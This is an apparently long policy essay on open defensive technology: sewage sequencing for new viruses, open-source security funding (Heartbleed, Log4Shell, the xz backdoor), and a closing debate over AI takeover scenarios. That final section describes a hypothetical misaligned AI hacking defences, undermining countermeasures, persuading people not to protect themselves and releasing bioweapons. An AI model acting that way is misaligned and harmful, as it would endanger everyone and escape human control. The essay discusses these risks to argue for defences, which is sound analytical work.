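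Enrichment uses molecular probes to capture the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. It greatly lowers the cost, but the probes in these studies targeted about 40 known respiratory viruses. Norovirus wasn't among them, and enrichment reduced its share of the sequences fivefold in one study and raised it 25-fold in another. A programme that relies entirely on enrichment may miss the unfamiliar viruses that sequencing is meant to detect.

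In this model the sequencing required each week follows a simple rule:

weekly reads needed = reads required for an alarm / (share at 1% × cumulative incidence at the alarm, in per cent)

Detecting an outbreak when a tenth as many people have caught the virus takes ten times as many sequencing reads. The cost at first rises more slowly than the number of reads, because each sample has fixed costs and sequencing on larger machines costs less per read.

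The Nucleic Acid Observatory estimated that a system for finding engineered viruses in sewage, costing about $1.5 million a year, would flag one that sheds like the Covid virus before 0.2% of people in the monitored areas had caught it. Influenza is harder to find in sewage. The Observatory estimated that flagging a virus that sheds like influenza before about 2% of people had caught it would take three of the largest available sequencing runs every week.

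### Telling a new virus from noise

Software recognises a known virus by comparing each read with a database of genomes. If someone has inserted other material into the virus, some reads can match the known genome for part of their length and then stop matching. SecureBio's software looks for these junctions, but most reads from an altered virus don't include one. In a simulation, the software flagged only 1.2% of reads from an altered virus, so finding an engineered virus this way takes far more sequencing than finding its natural relative.

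An entirely new virus may match nothing in the database, but the same is true of many harmless organisms in sewage, so the lack of a match is a very weak reason for alarm. Analysts can look for sequences that become more common each week, as those of a spreading virus would. IFP describes another possible method, in which AI predicts the shape of the protein that an unfamiliar read encodes. If the protein resembles the one influenza uses to enter cells, the software sends the read to a human reviewer.

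False alarms are a serious problem because real pandemics are so rare. SecureBio's junction detector produced 14 alerts in a trial on 35 billion read pairs. Reviewers could quickly dismiss 13, and the last came from a harmless laboratory tool derived from HIV. The detector raised an alert only after finding the same junction at least twice. Lowering that threshold to one would have produced about 12,000 alerts, while raising it to three would have produced four but given a real outbreak longer to grow.

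SecureBio plans to process an average of 80 billion pairs a week, which would produce about 32 alerts at the rate of that first test. Another laboratory's samples produced alerts at more than six times that rate, mostly because of sequencing errors. To help check alerts, SecureBio now gives leading AI models the flagged reads, a search tool and a set of criteria, and says this has reduced human reviewers' work by about 80%. This is a good use for an imperfect model, provided people regularly check a sample of the alerts it dismisses.

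### What the systems have found

SecureBio and its partners run CASPER, the largest public programme of this kind. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 sewage samples from 27 sites in nine states, covering 13 million people. The measured levels of Covid, influenza and RSV, another common respiratory virus, rose and fell in line with PCR tests and clinical data.

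CASPER's most striking result came from a sewage plant near Chicago that serves more than a million people. According to the news service CIDRAP, a sample taken on 14 September 2025 contained measles virus, apparently from a single patient. By March 2026 CASPER had detected measles 21 times. SecureBio acknowledges that it can't judge the system's sensitivity without knowing how many cases it missed. The Chicago result also came only on 3 October, 19 days after the sample was taken. The programme's fastest time from sample to warning since then is seven days.

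SecureBio also collects nasal swabs in Boston. By March 2026 it had collected more than 16,000 and found four kinds of common-cold coronavirus and over a dozen kinds of rhinovirus in them. These findings show that the methods can detect known viruses, but they are weaker evidence that the methods would detect an unfamiliar one. SecureBio plans to hire outsiders to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit.

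Government systems reach more people but mostly test for known germs. The US national wastewater system covers about 147 million people. In Oregon and Colorado, researchers found measles in sewage before doctors confirmed any cases. The Gentle Light's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease monitoring* reports a lead of days in one instance and about ten weeks in another. MacNeil's *A Wastewater Surveillance Program Sounds the Alarm on Avian Influenza* reports that a Texas programme that uses enrichment has found more than 400 human and animal viruses. In 2025, Britain's health security agency, UKHSA, began developing wastewater methods for detecting new threats. The CDC, the US national public-health agency, has asked for money for a "Biothreat Radar" that would include metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry.

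Much of SecureBio's work is open. Anyone can download 1.3 trillion sequencing reads from CASPER, the main analysis software, the code behind Grimm and colleagues' estimates, and a simulator for planning a new programme. IFP compares public sequencing data to public weather-radar data, which private forecasters used to build better tools than the government had. SecureBio initially withheld its detector for engineered viruses because someone who knew how it worked might design a virus to avoid it. The group said it hoped to fix the detector's weaknesses and then publish the code. That order is reasonable because a detector that works only while its design is secret could fail without anyone noticing.

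### Privacy

City sewage mixes material from so many people that a result rarely identifies anyone. But sewage from one CASPER site near an international airport contained the mumps strain from a vaccine that American doctors don't use, so SecureBio inferred that someone had probably been vaccinated shortly before flying in. The same result from a small aircraft, a prison or a block of flats could point to a particular person.

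Raw sequencing data can also include human DNA. IFP wants the US government to specify how laboratories must remove it before publishing the data, and to require only limited information about where and when each sample was collected. The Center for Health Security (2026) asks for federal rules on privacy and oversight as monitoring systems expand. Sampling large areas and delaying the publication of very local results would also help protect privacy.

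Personal air testers raise harder problems, because a record of when and where each one beeped could reveal its owner's movements. In his 2042 story, Buterin has people share this data through two cryptographic methods. Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures, so that they hardly change if any one person's data is left out. A zero-knowledge proof lets a device show that its report follows the rules without revealing the underlying data. These methods can keep the data from being misused, but only law and politics can restrain a government that uses an accurate public map to seal off a neighbourhood.

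### What an earlier warning buys

If infections double every five days, they double 5.6 times in four weeks, so a warning that comes four weeks sooner comes when there are about 49 times fewer infections (2^5.6).

The same arithmetic shows how much further a virus spreads when analysis is slow. Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Simulating detection of COVID-19 with wastewater MGS* (2025) uses a threshold of five reads for an alarm. By the rule above, a programme that produces a billion reads a week from Southern California's sewage would collect its fifth read when about 0.08% of people have caught the virus. By the time the result is known, about 0.6% have caught it if the result takes 14 days, compared with about 0.13% if it takes three.

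SecureBio is trying to make this improvement, from 14 days to three, with a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation. Against a fast virus, it would help as much as sequencing 4.6 times more deeply. If the virus doubles every two months, as in the stealth example, infections rise by only 14% in those 11 days. To detect a slow virus, a programme should spend its money on deeper sequencing and a wider range of samples.

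*Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth pathogens* is pessimistic about finding a stealth pathogen early enough to stamp it out. But it argues that a warning when one person in 1,000, or even one in 100, has the virus would still be much better than no warning. An earlier warning about HIV, for example, would have given people years more to protect themselves and develop treatments.

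### Warnings that nobody acts on

*Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes four clusters of illness in and around eastern Congo that looked like viral haemorrhagic fever. BEACON, an open-access monitoring service, reported them in March and April 2026, before any laboratory had confirmed Bundibugyo virus. Such clusters often have other causes, so the importance of these four is easier to see in hindsight. Still, the reports were public for weeks, and the outbreak kept growing.

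The same virus crossed the border into Uganda, but Uganda stopped it. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) reports 20 confirmed cases there by the time the outbreak ended in August, while Congo had more than 5,500. According to *Enablers of 7-1-7 timeliness* (2026), Uganda's government already had an emergency plan and put someone in charge within three hours of confirmation. The comparison isn't a fair test of the two responses, because the virus had spread undetected in Congo for months and there was fighting in the affected area. But it does suggest that a prepared government can contain an outbreak without any new technology.

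An alert from metagenomic sequencing is harder to act on than a confirmed case of Ebola, because there may be no patient. The Center for Health Security (2026) asks who would decide whether a strange sequence is a contaminant or a sign of the next pandemic, what result should trigger which response, and who has the authority to act. Officials can settle much of this in advance. One unexplained sequence might justify only repeating the analysis and running a PCR test on stored samples. If it turns up in a second city, officials could alert hospitals, and if it is also becoming more common, they could tell the public. Starting with small steps matters because a system that prompts school closures over a laboratory error will soon lose its funding.

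### Bringing the reproduction number below 1

An outbreak shrinks only when the reproduction number, R, is below 1. Suppose R starts at 3, meaning each infected person infects three others on average.

Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps all reduce the amount of live virus in the air. If a room's ventilation replaces its air twice an hour, adding filters equivalent to four more air changes an hour cuts the virus in the air to about a third. If 60% of all infections happen in rooms like this, cleaning their air this way prevents about 40% of spread and lowers R to 1.8. Much of the remaining spread happens in close conversations and in homes without filters.

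Now suppose that 60% of people take measures, such as wearing good masks and staying at home when infected, that prevent 80% of the infections they would otherwise pass on. That cuts spread by another 48%, and R falls to about 0.94. The last column of the table starts from 1,000 new infections in five days and assumes that each person infects others five days after catching the virus:

| Measures | R | New infections in five days, two months later |
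|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Still growing |
| Air cleaning only | 1.8 | Still growing |
| Personal measures only | 1.56 | Still growing |
| Both | 0.94 | About 450 |
| Both, if personal measures also protect the user equally well | 0.76 | About 40 |

Neither measure is enough by itself in this example. Without air cleaning, even perfectly effective personal measures would leave R at 1.2 if 60% of people took them. Air cleaning is valuable partly because it keeps working when people are tired of masks or don't believe the warning.

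The sums also hold only if careful and careless people mix at random. Friends and families often share habits, and if the careless 40% met only each other, R among them would stay at 1.8 and their outbreak would keep growing. Nor would these measures stop a much more contagious virus. Measles has an R of 12 or more where nobody is immune, and even the measures in the most favourable row of the table would leave it above 3.

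### Testing the 2042 story

In Buterin's story, filtered air and a simple protocol that 60% of people follow push R below 1, and the outbreak disappears within two months. Getting R below 1 is plausible, since the example above does so with moderate assumptions. Ending the outbreak that quickly is harder. At an R of 0.94, it would only halve in two months. Cutting new infections from 1,000 every five days to fewer than one in two months would require an R of about 0.56. With 60% of people following the protocol, air cleaning would have to prevent between 56% and 64% of spread, depending on how well the protocol also protects those who follow it. That would probably require good filters in homes as well as in offices and schools. Buterin does describe the filtering as heavy, so his story is demanding but mathematically possible.

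Buterin has also claimed "72x less spread" from defensive measures. If that means a 72-fold cut in R, it would take R from 3 to 0.04, which is far beyond anything in the table. When 40% of people take no precautions, personal measures can cut R by a factor of at most 2.5. Even with air cleaning that prevents 40% of spread, a 72-fold cut would require personal measures to prevent nearly 98% of the remaining infections, so almost everyone would have to follow them almost perfectly. The claim is much easier to defend if it refers to the number of infections after some time. If R falls from 3 to 0.94, each infected person infects about 3.2 times fewer people, so after four rounds of infection, or 20 days, there are roughly 100 times fewer new infections.

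The pocket air tester is the least certain part of the story. If it can read any genetic material, as a sequencer does, a software update could be enough to detect a new virus. A tester that relies on chemicals made for one virus would need new chemicals, which somebody would have to manufacture and deliver. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, Africa's public-health agency recommended four tests a week after laboratories confirmed the virus. That was quick, but developers had based those tests on sequences from earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks, and only one was suitable for use outside a central laboratory.

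### Open vaccines

The story also includes open instructions for a vaccine within weeks. PopVax, an Indian mRNA vaccine company, is among those working towards faster and more widely available vaccines. mRNA suits this goal because developers can aim a vaccine at a new virus largely by changing the vaccine's genetic sequence. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020.

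A vaccine design still has to be tested and manufactured. Regulators first authorised Moderna's vaccine that December, after large trials. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in May 2026 the WHO expected the most promising experimental Bundibugyo vaccine to take six to nine months to become available for trials. By August the WHO's experts were recommending trials of an existing vaccine for the more common Ebola species in the meantime. Open instructions could let more countries start production, but each factory would still need raw materials, sterile equipment and a way to show that its batches are safe, things that few ordinary hospitals have today.

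Buterin's "within weeks" is therefore realistic for publishing a design but very optimistic for vaccinating people. At a doubling time of five days, an unchecked virus would infect most of the population long before a vaccine arrived. If R were 0.94, new infections would fall from 1,000 every five days to about 30 every five days over nine months. That decline is far slower than the one in the story, but it would keep most people uninfected until a vaccine was ready, as long as they kept up their precautions throughout.

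## Keeping open tools maintained, adopted and paid for

A sewage monitor needs staff and fresh chemicals every week, and a security software library needs fixes for as long as anyone uses it. The people these tools protect can use them without paying, so the money for this work usually has to come from other sources.

### Why free protection is short of money

Suppose 10,000 companies use a free encryption library. Two full-time maintainers would cost $300,000 a year and reduce each company's losses from break-ins by an average of $1,000 a year. The total savings would be $10 million, more than 30 times the cost. But no company will spend $300,000 to save $1,000, and each would rather that the others paid. Romanutti (2026), in *This Is Fine (Until the Grant Runs Out)*, adds that a company that does pay may put itself at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. A team that maintains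 libp2p, networking software that several Ethereum programs depend on, recently appealed for help.

Protection against rare disasters is even harder to sell, because people don't see the losses it prevents. Suppose a monitoring system lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion pandemic from 2% to 1.9%. On average that is worth $1 billion a year, but it raises a country's chance of getting through ten years without such a pandemic only from 82% to 83%. There will probably be no such pandemic in that time with or without the system, so voters can't tell whether a minister was right to buy it.

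Using free software without contributing to it can still be expensive. A presentation from GlobalPlatform (2026) cites a study by Sam Boysel and Adrienn Lawson in which 45% of users kept private versions with their own changes. Maintaining these versions took 5,160 hours per release, or nearly three years of one person's time. Contributing to the shared project brought benefits worth two to five times the cost. This gives companies a financial reason to contribute, but mainly changes they need themselves. A company that uses a library unchanged has much less to gain by paying its maintainers.

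### Heartbleed and the $2,000 budget

OpenSSL is a library that websites use to encrypt their connections. In April 2014 the public learned that it had a flaw, called Heartbleed. A visitor's computer could send the server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for a copy. The server didn't check the length, so it filled the rest of the reply with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. The flaw exposed between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites.

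When the Heartbleed vulnerability was discovered, OpenSSL had no full-time developers and almost 1,500 unanswered reports and requests. Its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations (Walden, 2020, *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*). Afterward, a Linux Foundation fund paid for two full-time developers and a code audit, and other donations paid for two more developers. By the end of 2016, the number of changes per month had tripled, and the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

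OpenSSL's recovery was impressive, but large changes to the code began only in February 2015, ten months after the crisis, because the team first had to recruit people and agree on how to work. The project also received expert attention along with the money, so its recovery doesn't show what money alone would have achieved.

Before Heartbleed, the number of known flaws in OpenSSL would have misled donors about its security. People reported 66 vulnerabilities in the 16 years or so before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. Walden concludes that a short list of known flaws may only mean that nobody is looking hard for them.

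### Log4Shell, four years later

Log4j is a free component that records events in Java programs. A feature added in 2013 let it fetch information from elsewhere while writing an entry. An attacker could therefore type specially written text into a search box, and when the program recorded the search, Log4j would fetch the attacker's code and run it. An engineer at Alibaba reported this flaw, later called Log4Shell, in November 2021. Somebody else made it public before a fix was available.

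Log4j's maintainers had well-established procedures for approving code and released fixes for the 2021 flaw, but nobody had a list of the programs that contained Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reports that one US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about 18 years of work for one person. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer". Attackers used the flaw less than many experts had predicted, though, and the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure.

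The prediction about old copies has been right so far. According to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025 from Maven Central, the main public store of Java components, and about 13% of those downloads still contained the flaw. Sonatype runs the store but also sells tools for managing components, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. The 13% is also not the share of machines that are vulnerable, because automatic systems often download the same file repeatedly. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* acknowledges that repeat downloads inflate the totals.

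About 95% of the vulnerable components that developers download already have a safer version. Often another component brought in the old one, and nobody at the company is responsible for updating it. Paying maintainers to write more fixes doesn't solve this. The review board recommended better tools for producing a software bill of materials, a list of everything a program contains, so that owners can find the flawed component when the next warning comes.

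### The xz backdoor

Many versions of Linux include a compression program called xz. Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone since 2009. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes. The following spring, other accounts complained about how slowly Collin worked. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that xz was an "unpaid hobby project", as the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records. One of the accounts expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the work. Many of these accounts appeared nowhere else on the internet and were probably fake.

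By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 Tan published a first release and redirected reports from Google's OSS-Fuzz service to an address Tan controlled. In February 2024 Tan hid a back door in files that looked like test data. The back door would have let whoever controlled it run commands on many Linux servers without logging in.

The back door reached test versions of several Linux systems before Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins were using too much processor time and traced the cause to xz. The operation had lasted two years and five months.

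Openness let Tan, a stranger, earn Collin's trust and study how other programs would load xz. It also let Freund, who had no connection with the project, investigate without asking permission. An outsider who noticed slow logins in a closed product would have found it much harder to discover why. In *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Corbet (2024) accepts both of the common reactions, that the open-source community caught a sophisticated attack and that it was extremely lucky. He adds that companies with closed software aren't equipped to fight such an opponent either.

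The script that installed the back door was in the package that Linux distributors downloaded but not in the public source repository, so a volunteer who read every line in the repository would have missed it. Distributors can reduce this risk by building programs directly from the public source and comparing the results with each other.

Money might have made Collin easier to help and harder to pressure, but Corbet points out that well-paid maintainers also welcome strangers who offer good work. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reports that a long-standing contributor became xz's second main maintainer after the attack. It also warns that automation could make such attacks simpler. Posing as a helpful programmer for 29 months takes a person a lot of work, but AI agents could probably do it in hundreds of projects at once.

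### Why Let's Encrypt spread

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in December 2015, is one of the clearest successes of free defensive technology. A website needs a certificate before browsers will accept an encrypted connection to it without a warning. Owners usually had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automated the work:

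1. Software on the website's server asks for a certificate.
2. Let's Encrypt sends back a random code, and the software puts it at an agreed address on the site.
3. Let's Encrypt looks for the code there. If it finds it, whoever asked must control the site, so it issues the certificate.
4. The software installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

When Let's Encrypt opened, about 40% of the pages people loaded in Firefox were encrypted. By February 2020 the figure was 81%. Let's Encrypt then served nearly 192 million websites with 13 staff and a budget of about $3.35 million a year, or less than two cents per site.

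Let's Encrypt's automation probably mattered more than its price. A hosting company could switch on encryption for all its customers at once, without their having to do anything. Each site also benefited immediately, whether or not others joined. An established certificate company vouched for Let's Encrypt, so existing browsers accepted its certificates from the start. Browser makers added pressure, and in 2018 Google's Chrome began to label every unencrypted page "not secure". Let's Encrypt therefore doesn't account for the whole rise in encryption, but without free certificates those warnings would have hurt small sites most.

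Encryption protects the connection and doesn't make the website honest. A thief with a fake bank site can get a free certificate too.

### Ways to pay

| Source of money | Sum | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency | More than €23 million by late 2024 | Carry out agreed maintenance work |
| Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security | $5 million at its launch in 2022 | Improve the security of widely used projects |
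| Anthropic's gifts with Project Glasswing | $4 million, plus up to $100 million in credits for its AI model | Use them for security work |
| Governments' 2009 vaccine pledge | $1.5 billion, with a private foundation | Deliver vaccines at a capped price |
| Quadratic funding | Varies from round to round | Attract many small donors |
| Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme | An investment in each company | Give the investor a share |
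| Buterin's Balvi fund | $190 million from one donor fund | Publish research where viable |
| Buterin's January 2026 allocation | 16,384 ether, then worth $45 million | Build open, verifiable technology |

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency and Alpha-Omega come closest to paying for the maintenance that Heartbleed showed was missing. The agency has commissioned work on about 60 technologies, including nearly €600,000 for Log4j. Alpha-Omega has paid for a full-time security engineer at the Python Software Foundation. Neither sum is large for software that most of the economy uses, and the German government can cut the agency's budget at any time.

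Most of Anthropic's gift pays for the use of AI. If maintainers had received the whole $4 million, they would have had about $900 for each of the 4,458 reported flaws that had no known fix in November 2026. Maintainers' time is the scarcest resource, so cash for staff would probably help them more than credits.

Governments can also pay for results instead of work. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised to subsidise vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a common cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers got the subsidy only for vaccines they delivered, and more than 150 million children had received the vaccines by 2020. The vaccines were proprietary, so a buyer who wants an open design has to require it in the contract. The same approach could work for air filters or inspectable chips. In software, the US government is a very large user that pays little. Urgent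 Communications' *DHS review board deems Log4j an 'endemic' cyber threat* reports that the board urged federal agencies to contribute to open-source security for this reason.

Buterin helped develop quadratic funding to let the public decide where a pool of donated money goes. Each project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets 100², or $10,000, and the matching pool pays the $9,900 difference. If one person gives $100, the project gets only $100. When the pool is too small, every project's top-up shrinks. The rule rewards broad support, but one person with 100 fake accounts can turn $100 into $10,000. Buterin also concedes that it tends to become a popularity contest that funds the applications people can see and not the components underneath. OpenSSL, one of those components, would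 probably have done badly before Heartbleed.

In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors compare two components at a time and say which contributed more to a particular program. They don't have to judge large totals, which people do poorly. In one famous study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Competing AI models fill in the millions of comparisons that jurors have no time for, and the models whose answers best match the jurors' get the most weight. This could direct money to buried components like Log4j, if the jurors know what those components do.

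Some open tools can fund themselves through sales. Aerolamp, a company described on Manifund, sells an open-source lamp that disinfects air with far-UVC ultraviolet light. The lamp costs $500, compared with about $2,000 for other fixtures, and the founders think they could get the price below $200 at scale. Entrepreneur First's programme suits companies like this with a product to sell, but it is a much poorer fit for a shared software library, because an investor needs the company to earn money and may eventually want it to make the design proprietary.

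Buterin's own money has gone to riskier research. In 2022 Crypto Relief, an Indian Covid fund he had donated to, committed $100 million to work on airborne disease and long Covid. The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* lists ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light among the priorities. Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* reports another $90 million the following year. In 2025 Buterin pointed to progress on open-source vaccines and said that several Balvi grantees were building successful businesses on open source. He was judging his own grants, and an open vaccine that completes clinical trials would be a much stronger result.

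The January 2026 allocation is supposed to last several years. By 26 February, Buterin had sold 17,196 ether for about $35 million (Miller, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Sells ETH to Fund Ecosystem Initiatives*). He had sold more ether than he planned but raised $10 million less than the allocation was worth in January, because the average sale price was about 26% lower. A team that had been promised a fixed amount of ether would have had to cut its budget by a quarter within a month.

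The ether sale shows only that the money is available. Open Source For You's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Puts $45M Into Open Source Privacy* describes it as funding for privacy technology, open hardware and secure, verifiable software. Buterin didn't announce how much each project would get. Until he publishes a list of grants, outsiders can't connect this money with particular results or compare it with funding from the German agency, which names its projects and how much each receives.

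Any of these funding sources can end, so a project is safer with several. The Ethereum Foundation's Project Odin gives teams an adviser for a year to help them find other income, such as paid support contracts. Its first participants maintain Vyper, a programming language used to write programs that hold more than $2.3 billion. Romanutti says that teams usually start looking for money near the end of a grant, when they have the fewest choices. Odin is still a pilot, but teams can start looking earlier at very little expense.

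### Making owners of hijacked equipment liable

Grants don't make careless companies install repairs. Buterin suggested in 2025 that the owner or operator of equipment should be liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking it, and uses it in a catastrophe. He hoped this would give people everywhere a reason to secure their computers and biological laboratories. Because they could choose how to do so, the rule wouldn't go out of date as quickly as a list of required precautions.

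The incentive is weaker when the possible damage exceeds what an organization can pay. Suppose a hospital worth $50 million has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an AI will use its computers to cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the hospital can lose at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is only $5,000 a year. It has little reason to spend more than that on prevention, even though society would gain from spending up to $1 million.

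Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. An insurer that had to cover the full damage would charge careless owners more and might refuse to cover a hospital with unrepaired pumps. But insurers tend to avoid disasters that could bankrupt them, so a government would probably have to cover the largest losses with taxpayers' money. Hospitals and small companies would pass much of the remaining cost on to patients and customers. The burden would be heaviest for organisations with old equipment and no security staff, which are the least able to fix the problem themselves.

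Courts would also have to divide the blame. If an AI used 50,000 hijacked cameras, each owner's contribution might be tiny. Liability would also give an owner who discovered a break-in a reason to delete the evidence. A better rule would protect owners from liability if they install security fixes within a set time, keep records and report break-ins promptly. Lawmakers could try this rule on ordinary cyberattacks first, because courts and insurers have no past catastrophes of this kind to learn from.

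Volunteers who only write software wouldn't be liable under Buterin's proposal, because they don't own the equipment that gets hijacked. They might benefit if owners started paying for faster repairs. But owners worried about liability could also demand guarantees that no volunteer can give, or switch to closed products from companies that accept the risk. Volunteers who run servers or a network of air sensors would be directly exposed to liability. Buterin warns against applying liability everywhere, because people with little money should be able to innovate without fear of lawsuits.

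The European Union's 2024 product-liability law exempts free software developed outside a business, while a manufacturer that puts the software in a product remains responsible for the product. A law on hijacked equipment could protect volunteers similarly by exempting small non-commercial operators who take basic precautions.

### A checklist for judging a project

A funder or a hospital can ask an open project for five things before depending on it, though new projects will rarely have all five. A funder can supply the money and often help find a first user, but it can't do much for a project that nobody wants to maintain.

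1. **Named maintainers.** At least two people should be able to review changes and publish a release. Ask who would do the work if one of them were ill for six months.
2. **Several years' money.** The budget should cover repairs and support as well as new features. Check how much would remain if the largest donor left or a donation in cryptocurrency lost half its value.
3. **A first user.** A particular hospital, city or company should have agreed to install the tool and report what goes wrong. General expressions of interest don't count.
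4. **A measure of deployment.** For software, this could be the share of machines that run the current version, and for air filters, the number of people in rooms where the filters are working. Downloads and units shipped are poor substitutes.
5. **A plan for handover.** It should say who will receive the passwords, signing keys and web address, and how newcomers earn access in stages. Tan had moved xz's website to a service Tan controlled, but Collin had kept the project's main web address, so he could take the site back after the attack.

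## Testing the strategy against superhuman AI

Most of the attackers discussed so far have been criminals, spies or small groups with a laboratory. Open defences may stop people like these but still fail against superintelligence, which might find flaws that every scanner misses, design a virus that no monitor recognises, or talk people out of defending themselves.

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and settles humanity's fate by 2030. Buterin replied in July with an essay, *My response to AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and other AI-safety researchers answered that month on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. Buterin accepted for the sake of argument that a hostile superintelligence might arrive that soon, so the exchange was mostly about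 whether defences would hold against it.

### Buterin's case that defences could hold

In the scenario's worst ending, a hostile AI called Consensus-1 controls the world. It spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

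Buterin's answer has five steps:

1. By 2029 the scenario's world can cure cancer and ageing, so its technology is far beyond today's.
2. The scenario lets the leading AI use this progress to attack, but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are now.
3. If the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.
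4. With those in place, a virus would spread poorly and set off alarms. The AI would have to defeat the defences directly, hack them, or persuade people not to build them, and none of these is sure to work.
5. An AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose from an attack that partly fails, so even imperfect defences might deter it.

For biology, Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the reproduction number fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, taking measles from 12 to about 0.7. Cuts this large need nearly everyone to take part. The more moderate measures in the pandemic section cut spread 3.2-fold, or 4.8-fold with the same immune boost, which would still leave measles at 2.5.

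Early detection would also spoil the AI's plan to infect almost everyone before striking. If sewage monitors raised the alarm when 0.2% of people had the virus, the AI could still trigger it immediately, but would kill only those already infected. A virus that rarely reaches sewage could spread much further before it was detected. Buterin admits that these defences don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognise), but argues that neither could produce such a sudden and complete victory.

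On hacking, Buterin again expects developers to clean up critical software with AI bug-finders before releasing it. Bugs would remain where people can't say exactly what they want, and in programs that nobody considers critical. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a fair challenge to the scenario, but it doesn't help people if all 100 million copies work for the attacker. Buterin has also become more worried about cryptography. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported his concern in October, two months before Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found cryptographic weaknesses.

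To counter persuasion, Buterin wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interests. Taiwan's Message Checker, an app that scans for scams and rumours on the user's phone, is an early example. The person's AI could be slightly less capable than the persuader and still expose its tricks. If time is short, Buterin would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

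The essay also states three conditions that must all hold for the biological defences to work. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security independently of Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Meeting all three conditions would be difficult.

The second condition is easier to meet if countries run separate systems. Suppose 20 countries each run their own defences, and the AI has a 90% chance of disabling any one of them. If the outcomes are independent, it has a 12% chance of disabling all 20. If the countries all run the same software, the AI could exploit a single flaw to disable every system, and its chance of disabling all 20 is close to 90%. A popular open-source tool can create this problem because everyone adopts it. Countries can share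 designs and still reduce the danger by using several versions that different teams wrote independently.

Buterin prefers "armoring the sheep" to hunting wolves because of the same worry about single points of failure. Finding every possible attacker would require surveillance everywhere, which isn't workable without a world hegemon. A powerful AI could also take over the surveillance system and use it against the people it was supposed to protect, whereas it could do far less harm by taking over an air filter.

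### Kokotajlo: the defenders will be too far behind

Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could install the countermeasures quickly enough. But he expects no such company to exist by then. In his picture of 2028, the leading AI companies buy up their competitors, form partnerships with them or drive them out of business, until a few misaligned AIs do nearly all the research. ("Misaligned" means having goals that conflict with what people want.)

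Kokotajlo thinks that even a friendly AI would probably lose if it were six months behind. The leading AI might find a strategy the other had missed, or quietly undermine its countermeasures. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the fastest period of progress. But at least one of their AIs would have to be trustworthy, and he expects the extra work of making it trustworthy to take more than three months.

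Six months could be an enormous lead. In a November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil described an intelligence explosion as AIs improving AI research so quickly that they make perhaps ten years of progress in six months (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). A defender six months behind would then be about as badly placed as someone using 2016 technology in 2026.

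Tom Davidson, another researcher in the exchange, replied that six months matters much less once physical work begins. He expects both a takeover and installing broad physical defences to take years. If a filter programme needs four years, starting six months late is a setback but does not decide the outcome.

Kokotajlo and Davidson are probably each right about different defences. In hacking and persuasion, an AI can use a new idea almost immediately, so a six-month lead could decide the outcome. Building factories, robots and filters takes longer. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the engineer geohot (2026) makes this point against fast-takeover stories in general, arguing that making a chip takes three months and shipping parts cheaply from China takes three weeks, regardless of the customer's intelligence. But these delays also slow the defenders, and they do little to slow a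 biological attack, because a virus copies itself once released, while somebody has to make and install every filter.

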